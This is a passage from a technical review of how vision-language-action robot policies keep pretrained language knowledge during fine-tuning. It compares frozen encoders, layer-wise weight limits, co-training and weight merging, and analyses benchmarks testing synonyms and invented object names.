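To avoid this trade-off, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, use two image encoders, one frozen and one trained. For an image o, the rest of the network receives both outputs joined end to end:

z = [φ_frozen(o), φ_train(o)]

π0 has one image encoder, so they duplicate it and freeze one copy. OpenVLA already has two, so they freeze one and train the other.

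The vision-language-action model (VLA) is also co-trained and uses a new format for actions. It writes each movement as ordinary digits, such as 0.0312, so it can reuse what it learned about producing text. It therefore doesn't need a new output layer like the one that hindered the pretrained language model in GLAM.

Each change on its own raised OpenVLA's average success on four simulated tasks from 35% to between 50% and 56%. Digits and co-training together raised it to 78.2%, and adding the frozen encoder made almost no difference (78.5%). All of these tests used the original instructions.

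The frozen encoder made a difference on only one of two tasks when Grover and colleagues reworded the instructions. Both versions in the table use digits and co-training, so they differ only in the encoder.

| Task | Instruction | Both encoders trained | One encoder frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a can | Original | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| Pick up a can | Reworded | 62.5% | 84.5% |
| Move one object near another | Original | 80.3% | 77.6% |
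| Move one object near another | Reworded | 82.1% | 78.2% |

The paper's examples of reworded instructions, "grasp the can" and "get the can", change the verb but keep the noun, so they don't show how the frozen encoder handles unseen names.

On a real robot arm, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. With a carrot and a knife on the table, OpenVLA picked up the requested carrot in 48% of trials with the full method and 20% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the two methods differ in encoder, action format and training data, so the results don't isolate the encoder's effect. The full method also increased OpenVLA's time per action from 1.53 to 2.30 seconds.

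### Limiting how far each layer can move

A developer can also let every layer change but hold some of them close to their pretrained values. Huang and colleagues do this with a method called MAPS. Let θ₀ be a layer's pretrained weights and θ̃ its weights after an ordinary training step. MAPS then moves the weights part of the way back:

θ = θ̃ − λ r (θ̃ − θ₀)

Here r is the share of the layer's current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. It is zero if the layer did not move further away. The strength λ differs between layers. With n layers in order from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the language model, layer k has

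λ_k = λ_max (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

MAPS applies the strongest pull to DINOv2 and none to the end of the language model. It applies the pull only at steps where the gradient's direction meets a further condition.

Suppose a weight's distance from its pretrained value was 0.10 and an ordinary step increases it to 0.12. Then r is 0.02/0.12, or one sixth. With λ = 1, the distance returns to 0.10. With λ = 0.5 it ends at 0.11, and with λ = 3 it falls to 0.06.

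MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate on new categories from 12.0% to 26.7%, higher than any of the freezing schemes achieved. Using the same λ for every layer gave only 14.0%. MAPS also raised the score of a larger VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, from 0.7% to 12.7%, but a third model, MiniVLA-VQ, improved only from 27.3% to 29.3%. Huang and colleagues chose λ_max separately for each model and benchmark, using values from 0.5 to 3.2, so other developers may have to search for a good value too.

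On LIBERO tasks outside the training set, MAPS succeeded in 4.75% of episodes and a duplicate image encoder in 3.75%. With ten trials for each of 40 tasks, that is 19 successes against 15, too few to rank the methods.

The researchers trained a real robot arm to lift a Coke can, then replaced the can with a Red Bull can. The robot lifted the Red Bull can in all ten trials with MAPS and in five with ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions did worse with the Coke can, succeeding in five and three trials respectively, so the new name evidently wasn't the main difficulty. The robot also did not have to choose between the two cans.

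### Blocking the action module's gradients

Knowledge insulation, introduced in 2025, stops the action module's gradients from reaching the VLM's weights during training, while still letting the action module receive the VLM's output. The VLM can then learn from other data, as in π0.5, which combines knowledge insulation with co-training on image-text data.

Xu and colleagues propose to improve the action module instead. They split the policy into two factors:

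π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor describes which movements are plausible in the scene, and the second describes how well each movement fits the instruction. If four objects are equally easy to reach, the first factor gives each a probability of 25%, and the second has to raise the probability of the one named in the instruction.

APT trains the action module in two stages. In the first, the module receives images but no instructions, and the VLM is frozen. The second stage adds the instruction and extra layers. The whole network can then be trained together, with the VLM's learning rate set to a tenth of the action module's. By this point the module has already learned to produce movements, so using the instruction is the main way left to reduce the loss.

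In simulated tests of the method, an arm had to pick up one of four objects and put it on a plate or in a bowl. The policy trained on 25 objects, and the test used ten others with new shapes, colours and categories. A policy that picked at random would choose the right object 25% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent for the same architecture trained in four ways.

| Action module starts from | VLM | Trained objects | New objects | New objects and surroundings |
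| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | Fine-tuned | 88 | 56 | 34 |
| Random weights | Gradients blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 |
| First-stage training | Gradients blocked | 96 | 74 | 62 |
| First-stage training | Fine-tuned | 98 | 84 | 58 |

The VLM in these versions had no image-text data to learn from, so blocking the gradients had the same effect as freezing it. Freezing alone raised success with new objects by only two points. Pretraining the action module raised success by 16 points when the VLM was frozen and by 28 points when it was fine-tuned.

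Once the action module had been pretrained, fine-tuning the VLM seemed to help with new objects (84%, against 74% with the VLM frozen) but not when the surroundings were also new (58% against 62%). All the scores are even numbers, which would fit 50 episodes per test. If so, both differences could be due to chance, but the rise from 56% to 84% almost certainly is not. The evidence against freezing the VLM is therefore weaker than the evidence for pretraining the action module.

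Some of the new objects may also not have been entirely new to APT, because its robot pretraining included a simulated dataset with over 3,000 named objects. A version without large-scale pretraining did much worse on new objects.

Xu and colleagues also tested APT against π0.5 on a real arm, after fine-tuning each on 30 demonstrations. With new objects, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 11. π0.5 sometimes took the wrong object when two had similar colours, such as an eggplant and grapes. But the two systems also differ in source VLM, pretraining data and action format, so the result does not isolate the effect of the two-stage training.

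### Adding image-text data

Co-training can update the whole network while still training it on words that the robot data lack. ByteDance Seed co-trained GR-3, a VLA with four billion parameters. Robot data train both the VLM and the action module, while image-text data, such as captions and questions about pictures, train only the VLM. The two kinds of data have equal weight.

To train GR-3 for pick-and-place on a real robot, ByteDance Seed collected 35,000 demonstrations with 101 objects. It then tested the model on 45 other objects, with five on the table at a time. More than 70% of those 45 objects belonged to categories absent from the robot data. GR-3 put the right object in the container in 57.8% of trials, compared with 40% for π0 fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

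GR-3 and π0 also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the gap between 40% and 57.8% does not measure the effect of co-training. GR-3's training also makes the model use the instruction by including some impossible requests, such as one for a knife when there is none, which it must label invalid.

ByteDance Seed also trained GR-3 without the image-text data, which isolates the effect of co-training. This version did about as well as the full one on trained objects, but worse than π0 on new objects. Its score on new objects must have been below 40%, so co-training added at least 18 points. That figure has a wide margin of error because the test used only 45 objects, but the pattern is what one would expect if image-text data preserve knowledge of words absent from the robot training.

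A few demonstrations helped even more. ByteDance Seed recorded people handling the 45 new objects while wearing a virtual-reality headset, up to ten times per object and for about 30 minutes in total. Further training on these recordings raised GR-3's success with the objects from 57.8% to 86.7%. The objects were then no longer unseen, but a developer who knows which names users will need may find collecting demonstrations easier than improving the encoder.

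### Merging the weights afterwards

Aissi and colleagues try to restore language abilities after robot training has finished. For each layer, they subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's. They then use singular value decomposition to split the difference into separate directions of change, each a product of two vectors u_k and v_k with a size σ_k. The merged layer is

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

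Setting every α_k to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting them all to 1 gives the VLA. A short training run on robot demonstrations and VLM-written captions chooses values in between, changing only the α_k.

For π0.5, the method recovered most of PaliGemma's ability to answer questions about images. Despite co-training, π0.5 scored 8.2% on VQAv2, while the merged model scored 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. The merged model's success rate on three LIBERO suites averaged 90.2%, compared with 91.3% before merging. The method worked less well for π0-FAST, a VLA that produces actions as tokens. Its VQAv2 score rose from 9.9% to 28.9%, but its LIBERO average fell from 80% to 71%.

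A plain average of the two sets of weights does not work. A half-and-half mixture of PaliGemma and π0-FAST never completed a LIBERO task.

None of these results involves an unseen name in an instruction to a robot. The merged model might answer "kettle" when asked what is on the table and still fail to reach for the kettle. Kachaev and colleagues built Act2Answer because text answers cannot reveal such failures.

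### Forgetting skills and forgetting words

A VLA can appear resistant to forgetting if it is tested only on skills that its latest training still covers. ByteDance Seed found no clear drop in GR-3's performance on the old objects after training it on the new ones, but that training also included the earlier robot and image-text data.

The model gets no practice with words outside the robot data. In Aissi and colleagues' tests, π0.5 kept its skills but lost most of its ability to answer questions in words. A VLA that can still perform all its old tasks after further training may therefore have lost the link between "cup" and "mug".

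To test for that loss, developers would need a VLA that can already act on names absent from its robot data. They would train it on unrelated tasks and then test the same names again. Kachaev and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned OpenVLA, but it scored near chance in most categories from the start. Magma would be a better subject because it had more knowledge to lose.

The table compares the methods by their results on unseen object names, or on the closest available test. The last column shows whether the two results come from experiments that differ only in the method.

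| Method | What is trained | Test | Result | Only the method differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing the VLM, new action module | Action module | New objects, one of four | 58%, against 56% with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Freezing the VLM, pretrained action module (APT) | Action module | New objects, one of four | 74%, against 84% with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Freezing the language model (MiniVLA-OFT) | Image encoders, action module | New categories | 2.7%, against 12.0% with fine-tuning | Yes |
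| Freezing SigLIP (MiniVLA-OFT) | Everything else | New categories | 22.7%, against 12.0% with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Freezing DINOv2 in a compact policy | Everything else | No unseen names; trained LIBERO tasks | 77.2%, against 97.0% with fine-tuning | Yes |
| One frozen and one trained image encoder (OpenVLA) | Everything except the frozen encoder | No unseen names; reworded instructions for two tasks | 84.5% and 78.2%, against 62.5% and 82.1% with both trained | Yes |
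| Limits by layer (MAPS, MiniVLA-OFT) | Everything | New categories | 26.7%, against 12.0% without limits | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation with co-training (π0.5) | Everything, with the action module's gradients blocked from the VLM | New objects, one of four | 70%, against 30% for π0 | No |
| Co-training (GR-3) | Everything | New objects, one of five | 57.8%, against less than 40% without image-text data | Yes |
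| Co-training (GR-3), compared with π0 | Everything | New objects, one of five | 57.8%, against 40% for π0 | No |
| Merging weights (π0.5) | Mixing coefficients | No unseen names; questions answered in text | 48.7%, against 8.2% before merging | Yes |

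## Synonyms and invented words in current robot policies

Most of the tests in the previous section gave the robot new objects, but *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wording of the instructions. It added 4,092 new instructions for the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which can be told apart only by their instructions. For example, "Turn on the stove" became "Turn on the range", "Could you turn on the stove?" or "The stove is still off".

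Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote and checked the paraphrases. Fifteen people then judged a sample of 205, and for 204 of them a majority agreed that the paraphrase called for the same behaviour as the original.

### What a new object name costs

Kim and colleagues tested seven versions of five VLAs. The LIBERO-Goal instructions in the fine-tuning data always use the same name for each object, so a stove is never called a "cooktop". The table gives success rates in percent. Its last two columns separate paraphrases that keep the trained object names from those that replace them.

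| Policy | Original instructions | All paraphrases | Object names kept | Object names replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on four LIBERO suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| π0.5 with its VLM frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
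| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |

Paraphrasing lowered the policies' scores by 22.8 to 51.9 points, and new object names caused most of the drop. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks made no difference.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found similar losses when they reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions but kept every object name. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points and π0.5 lost 7.2, compared with 7.9 and 9.1 in LIBERO-Para when the names stayed the same. The original OpenVLA lost far more, 36.8 points, even though it still received the trained names.

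Kim and colleagues conclude that current VLAs rely more on matching the surface form of keywords than on understanding them. Their test can't establish this because it doesn't include invented words as a control.

A policy can also sometimes identify the task from the verb. Only one of the ten tasks involves turning something on, so a policy can obey "turn on the range" without knowing what a range is. When a paraphrase changed only the object's name, success averaged about 71% across the seven policies, compared with 95% for the original instructions. The average in the last column of the table is 44% because most of those paraphrases also change the verb or the sentence structure.

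#### The frozen VLM

In one version of π0.5, Kim and colleagues froze the VLM and fine-tuned only the action module. If fine-tuning destroys knowledge of synonyms, this version should have handled new names better than the fully fine-tuned π0.5. But replacing the trained names lowered its success by 40% (from 50.0 to 30.2), compared with 37% for the fully fine-tuned version. The frozen version had not learned even the original tasks well, though, so its failures could have come from poor control.

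To look for such failures, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed episode with the average path of successful episodes. They counted a failure as near if its path was no further from the average than the most unusual successful path. Near failures made up 12.5% of all episodes for the frozen version and between 1.6% and 5.2% for the others. They suggest that the frozen VLM sometimes identified the task correctly but the action module could not carry it out.

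For all seven policies, most failures (79.5–95.5%) were far from the successful path. Kim and colleagues attribute these to misidentified tasks, but the distance alone doesn't show which object the gripper went to. A robot that reaches the right bowl, misses it and wanders until time runs out could also end up far from the average path.

#### Later policies on the same test

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the LIBERO-Para instructions on six publicly released policies. Scores ranged from 51% to 82%, even though the policies were within 1.6 points of each other on the standard LIBERO tasks. Kim and colleagues had also tested two of these policies, π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and got almost the same scores.

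UnifoLM-VLA-0 scored highest, at 82.2%, but this result is less certain than some of the others because Wang and colleagues grade the run as only a near-reproduction of the official procedure. Among the three policies that met their strictest standard, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 scored highest, at 74.3%. Wang and colleagues did not report separate scores for new object names, so it is unclear whether the better policies handle synonyms better or only other kinds of rewording.

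The rankings also depend on the choice of paraphrases. Cosmos Policy ranked second of the six on the reworded instructions of another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, but fifth on LIBERO-Para.

### Choosing a bowl and picking it up

Kurihara and Sunamoto's experiment includes invented words, which LIBERO-Para lacks. They tested a version of GR00T N1.7 that NVIDIA had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial with the VLM frozen. Two LIBERO-Spatial tasks share a scene with one black bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. The robot has to put one of the bowls on a plate, and only the landmark word, "stove" or "wooden cabinet", indicates which one.

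Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced the landmark word with five synonyms for each task (such as "hob" for the stove and "sideboard" for the cabinet), three invented words, and a synonym of the other landmark.

| Landmark word | Stove task: approached the bowl on the stove | Stove task: completed | Cabinet task: approached the bowl on the cabinet | Cabinet task: completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
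| Trained word | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Synonyms | 237 of 250 | 225 of 250 | 223 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Nonce words | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| Synonym of the other landmark | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

When the instruction used a synonym for the other landmark, the robot went to the other bowl in 41 of 50 episodes of the stove task and all 50 of the cabinet task. The meaning of the new words therefore guided the choice, which is hard to explain by surface matching. Invented words had not been a problem for GLAM's agent, because the same words appeared in its text description of the room. GR00T had only camera images, and it rarely chose either bowl when given an invented word.

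The robot sometimes chose the right bowl but failed to finish the task. In the cabinet task, it completed 67.6% of episodes with synonyms and 100% with the trained word. It had approached the right bowl in 54 of the 81 failures and neither bowl in the other 27, and it never approached the wrong one. In the stove task, only "hotplate" was clearly worse than the trained word, with 31 completions in 50 episodes.

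Poor synonyms don't seem to be the reason. "Chest of drawers" describes the cabinet fairly well, but the robot completed only about half of its episodes with that name, compared with 45 of 50 with "cupboard". Kurihara and Sunamoto also queried the VLM that NVIDIA used to build GR00T's own, and it favoured the right bowl for almost every synonym. This is only indirect evidence about GR00T, because GR00T keeps 16 of that model's 28 layers and further training changed their weights.

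### Swapping one word's vector

GR00T's VLM outputs a vector for each token of the instruction and for each part of the camera images. These vectors pass through a small network called the connector before the part of the policy that generates movements uses them. If h₁ to hₙ are the VLM's output vectors and C is the connector, the movement generator receives

(z₁, …, zₙ) = C(h₁, …, hₙ)

The connector contains attention layers, so each z can depend on every h.

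Kurihara and Sunamoto gave the robot an instruction that named one landmark and replaced that word's vector with the vector for the other landmark. When they did this before the connector, the robot went to the other bowl in all 50 episodes of each task. The same swap after the connector changed the robot's choice in none of the 50 episodes of one task and one of the 50 in the other.

The difference arises because the connector spreads information about the landmark to other positions. A swap before the connector therefore changes all of its outputs, while a swap after it leaves the original landmark's influence in the other vectors. Kurihara and Sunamoto divided the vectors after the connector into those for the landmark word, the rest of the instruction, and the images. Replacing any two of these three groups sent the robot to the other bowl in 41 to 50 of 50 episodes.

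For the five synonyms with the lowest completion rates, they also replaced the synonym's vector with the trained word's vector before the connector. The robot then completed 244 of 250 episodes, up from 158. It was evidently capable of the movement, and a different vector for one word had been enough to disrupt it. The result doesn't show whether the VLM produces an unsuitable vector for "sideboard" or the connector mishandles a good one, and either may be the cause.

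### Training on varied wording

Training with several names for the same object can make the policy less sensitive to such differences. Kurihara and Sunamoto fine-tuned GR00T again on the same demonstrations, but alternated "stove" with "hotplate" and "wooden cabinet" with "chest of drawers". They also varied the landmark in a third task and kept the VLM frozen. The table shows how often the robot completed the cabinet task with the four synonyms still absent from training. Each range covers three training runs.

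| Parts trained | Instructions used in training | Completed with unseen synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connector and movement generator | Original | 61.5–65.0% |
| Connector and movement generator | Varied verbs | 64.7–69.5% |
| Connector and movement generator | Varied landmark names | 98.5–100% |
| Connector only | Original | 59.5–65.0% |
| Connector only | Varied landmark names | 98.5–99.0% |

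Training with one extra name for the cabinet repaired performance with four other names. Because the VLM's weights did not change, its output for "sideboard" must already have contained the information the robot needed, and the connector only had to learn to use it. Copying only the retrained movement generator, without the retrained connector, into a policy trained on the original wording also improved performance, raising completion to between 87.5% and 91.0%.

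As a side effect of the new training, the policy often went to the bowl on the cabinet when given an invented word, completing the cabinet task in 10 to 15 of 50 episodes. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a general preference for that bowl. But the version with only its connector retrained completed just 4 to 6 such episodes with an invented word, so this preference cannot explain a score of 98.5% or more with synonyms.

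Li and colleagues tried a similar fix on the original OpenVLA, training low-rank adapters on 210 paraphrases of the LIBERO-Spatial instructions. Its success with paraphrases rose from 47.6% to 83.6%, compared with 50.8% after equally long training on the original wording. It also reached 83.6% on phrasings withheld from training. The policy still failed almost every time when given the instruction for another task, which shows that it was still using the instruction. All the paraphrases keep the object names, so the experiment shows that OpenVLA can learn to handle new phrasing but does not test new names.

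One remedy that has been tested needs no training. At every step, OpenVLA runs on the original instruction and three paraphrases, and the robot takes the action closest to the other three. With this method, success fell from 85.6% to 68.8%. Choosing among the actions this way can reduce random errors, but not a systematic error that the paraphrases share.

### Why "ramekin" breaks the pattern

A third task in Kurihara and Sunamoto's study gave the opposite result. The robot had to take the bowl next to the ramekin, a small baking dish. It completed 12.8% of episodes when synonyms replaced "ramekin" and 70.9% when invented words did. If the word's meaning had guided the robot, it should have done better with the synonyms.

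The robot usually approached the right bowl with either kind of word. The gripper came within 10 cm of it in 225 of 250 episodes with synonyms and in 149 of 151 with invented words. It came within 6 cm in 37 episodes with synonyms and in 119 with invented words. The synonyms seem to have disrupted the last few centimetres of the movement more than the choice of bowl. When Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced the synonyms' vectors with the vector for "ramekin" before the connector, the robot completed all 251 episodes.

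They do not explain why real words did more harm than invented ones. Perhaps "ramekin" is rare in the VLM's pretraining data, so the VLM represents it mostly through word fragments. Its vector might then be closer to those of invented words than to those of ordinary kitchen words. Comparing the vectors would test this.

In the ramekin task, the robot approaches the right bowl even with an invented word, so the task can't be used to test whether it understands the synonyms. But it does show that a policy can fail with a synonym for reasons other than choosing the wrong object.

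### Ignored, memorised or poorly carried out

A policy might fail with a new name because it ignores all names, uses them to retrieve memorised movements, or interprets the new name correctly but cannot turn it into a reliable movement. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| How the policy treats the name | With a synonym | With a nonce word | With a trained name and the object in a new place |
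| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | Same result as with the trained name | Same result as with the trained name | Behaviour depends only on the image |
| Uses it to retrieve a movement | Works if its vector is close enough to the trained one | Usually fails | Arm goes to the old place |
| Understands it but carries it out poorly | Right object, unreliable completion | No consistent choice | Right object |

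#### When the name is ignored

The clearest evidence that policies ignore language comes from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the LIBERO layouts but gives the policy a different task from the one it learned in that scene. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the gripper touches the named object and the percentage in which it touches the target of the old task. An episode can count toward both.

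| Policy | All tasks: named object | All tasks: old target | Objects absent from fine-tuning: named object | Objects absent from fine-tuning: old target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 6.0 | 87.3 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 72.4 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 20.7 | 74.0 |

Scores for new objects are low, but novelty does not seem to be the main problem. In another part of the benchmark, which asks for different objects without requiring them to be new, π0.5 touched the named object in only 11.4% of episodes. LIBERO-CF is therefore better evidence about ignored instructions than about unseen names.

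Even so, the policies did not ignore the names completely. In the part of the benchmark that asks for objects from the background, removing the old target from the scene raised the average rate of touching the named object from 39.0% to 64.4%. Fang and colleagues also found a way to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the original policy. They trained a second policy that receives no instruction, then combined the two policies' actions:

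a = a_image + ω (a_instruction − a_image)

Suppose the image alone leads to a movement of 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm, a shift of 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the formula increases the shift to 9 cm, so the arm moves only 1 cm to the left. For objects absent from fine-tuning, using the formula raised π0.5's rate of touching the named object from 20.7% to 36.4%, but the policy completed the task in only 10.3% of episodes, up from 6.9%.

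A policy that ignores the instruction should lose nothing when a synonym replaces the trained name, so ignored language can't account for the losses in LIBERO-Para. Li and colleagues measured how much a policy depends on the instruction by giving it the instruction for another task in the same suite. If S_correct and S_wrong are its success rates at the original task with the correct and the wrong instruction, the share of its success that depends on the instruction is

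(S_correct − S_wrong) / S_correct

For OpenVLA-OFT, this share was 100% on LIBERO-Goal but only 2% on LIBERO-Object, where the task can be inferred from the scene. Another policy can give a different result on the same suite. When Kurihara and Sunamoto named a different object in LIBERO-Object, their version of GR00T completed the original task in only 1 of 500 episodes.

Whether a policy uses a phrase depends partly on its training data. In LIBERO-Spatial every bowl goes on the plate, and GR00T still put the bowl there in 196 of 200 episodes when the instruction named another destination. Kurihara and Sunamoto then fine-tuned GR00T on demonstrations with three destinations. The robot put the bowl in the named place in 16–19% of episodes when the wording did not vary with the destination, in 72–76% when it varied in a quarter of the relevant demonstrations, and in 90–95% when it varied in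 all of them.

#### When the name retrieves a movement

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested the memorised-movement explanation using only object names seen in training. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects, such as an apple or a mug, on a table with five regions. During training, each object appeared in three of the regions. In the test, it appeared in the other two, where the arm had practised grasping other objects.

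With SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, the arm ended within 5 cm of the named object in every episode when the pairing of object and region was familiar, but in only 2% of episodes when the pairing was new. The success rate fell from 44% to zero, though the arm still grasped something in 31% of episodes. Picking one of the five objects at random would have led the arm to the right one 20% of the time. The 2% result is consistent with the policy sending the arm to regions where the named object appeared in training, since the test never puts the object there.

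When objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of episodes after training on 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000, so more data did not help. Even with a single object on the table, it succeeded in only 15%, so finding an object in an arbitrary position was difficult. Emukpere and colleagues did not test unseen names, but their results suggest a limit on what synonyms can achieve. If a policy can follow an instruction containing "mug" only when the mug is in a familiar place, even a perfect match between "cup" and "mug" won't help when the mug is elsewhere.

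Kurihara and Sunamoto's two bowl tasks do not rule out this kind of memory, because the stove and the cabinet stayed where they had been in training. The policy could have reached the right bowl by using the vector for "hob" to retrieve the movement it had learned for "stove", without locating the stove in the image. Kurihara and Sunamoto mention another 2026 paper, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, which explains GR00T's failures this way. The swap experiments also fit this explanation, since a vector close to the one for "wooden cabinet" might retrieve a slightly different movement that brings the gripper near the bowl but misses it.

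#### When the name is understood but the movement fails

Repairing the connector worked, which supports the third explanation. Training on "chest of drawers" would not have fixed "sideboard" unless the VLM represented the two words in related ways. Probes on Act2Answer similarly detected correct answers inside policies that then chose the wrong picture. GR00T, however, usually chose the right bowl and failed afterwards.

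This evidence comes mainly from four furniture words in one task, and GR00T behaved differently in other LIBERO suites. In LIBERO-Goal, it completed 248 of 250 episodes with synonyms for the destination. In LIBERO-Object, it completed 432 of 450 episodes when the synonym shared a token with the trained object name, but only 1 of 50 with a synonym that shared none. That last result looks much more like surface matching, although it comes from a single word. Kurihara and Sunamoto did not record where the gripper went in those episodes, so the robot may have chosen the right object and then failed to pick it up.

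Real-robot trials by Fang and colleagues show that a policy can respond correctly to unseen object names even when fine-tuning has given it a strong habit. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup, then asked it for a cube or a basketball, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. It succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the cube and 6 of 10 with the basketball. In four of the five failed cube trials, it repeated the behavior it had learned in fine-tuning.

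Researchers could combine the two kinds of test, using a synonym and moving the object it names, to distinguish memorised movements from an understanding of the scene. With the two bowls, they could swap the stove and the cabinet, each with its bowl, and then ask for the bowl on the "hob". A policy that only retrieves a movement would go to the stove's old position, while one that connects the word to the image would go to its new position.
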